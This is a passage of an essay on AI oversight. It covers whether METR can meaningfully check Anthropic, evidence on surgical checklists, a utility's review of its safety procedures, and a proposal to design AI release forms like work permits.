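These examples come from one company that chose to cooperate. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check because it has too few people, it has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and, by its own admission, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR's later work gives this some support. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities.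 METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Anthropic has since accepted stronger terms. Akinai Kanehiro (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reports that six METR staff now have nearly the same access as the company's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their analysis. A law could go further by guaranteeing access, so that evaluators could criticise a company without worrying that it would shut them out, though the social ties would remain.

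### When paperwork improves safety

Some paperwork does prevent harm. Haynes and colleagues (2009) found that deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8% after surgical teams at eight hospitals around the world began using a 19-item checklist. But Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall in deaths after 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted surgical checklists under pressure from the province. The first study had no separate comparison group, so other improvements may explain part of its result. Some Ontario teams may also have ticked the boxes without making the checks.

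Water Source's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering* describes how the Australian utility Logan Water examined five of its routine safety procedures. The trial concluded that Logan Water should abandon the cards reminding workers to stop and think, because they wasted time and damaged the credibility of the safety system. It found that permits to work were strongly associated with clutter but still useful. A permit can stop a dangerous job from starting until someone has confirmed, for example, that the power is off.

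An AI developer could design its release form like a permit, so that engineers cannot release a model until the testing team has attached the results and a named executive has responded to any warnings in them. If the form only has a box to confirm that testing is complete, a busy manager can tick it without opening the results.
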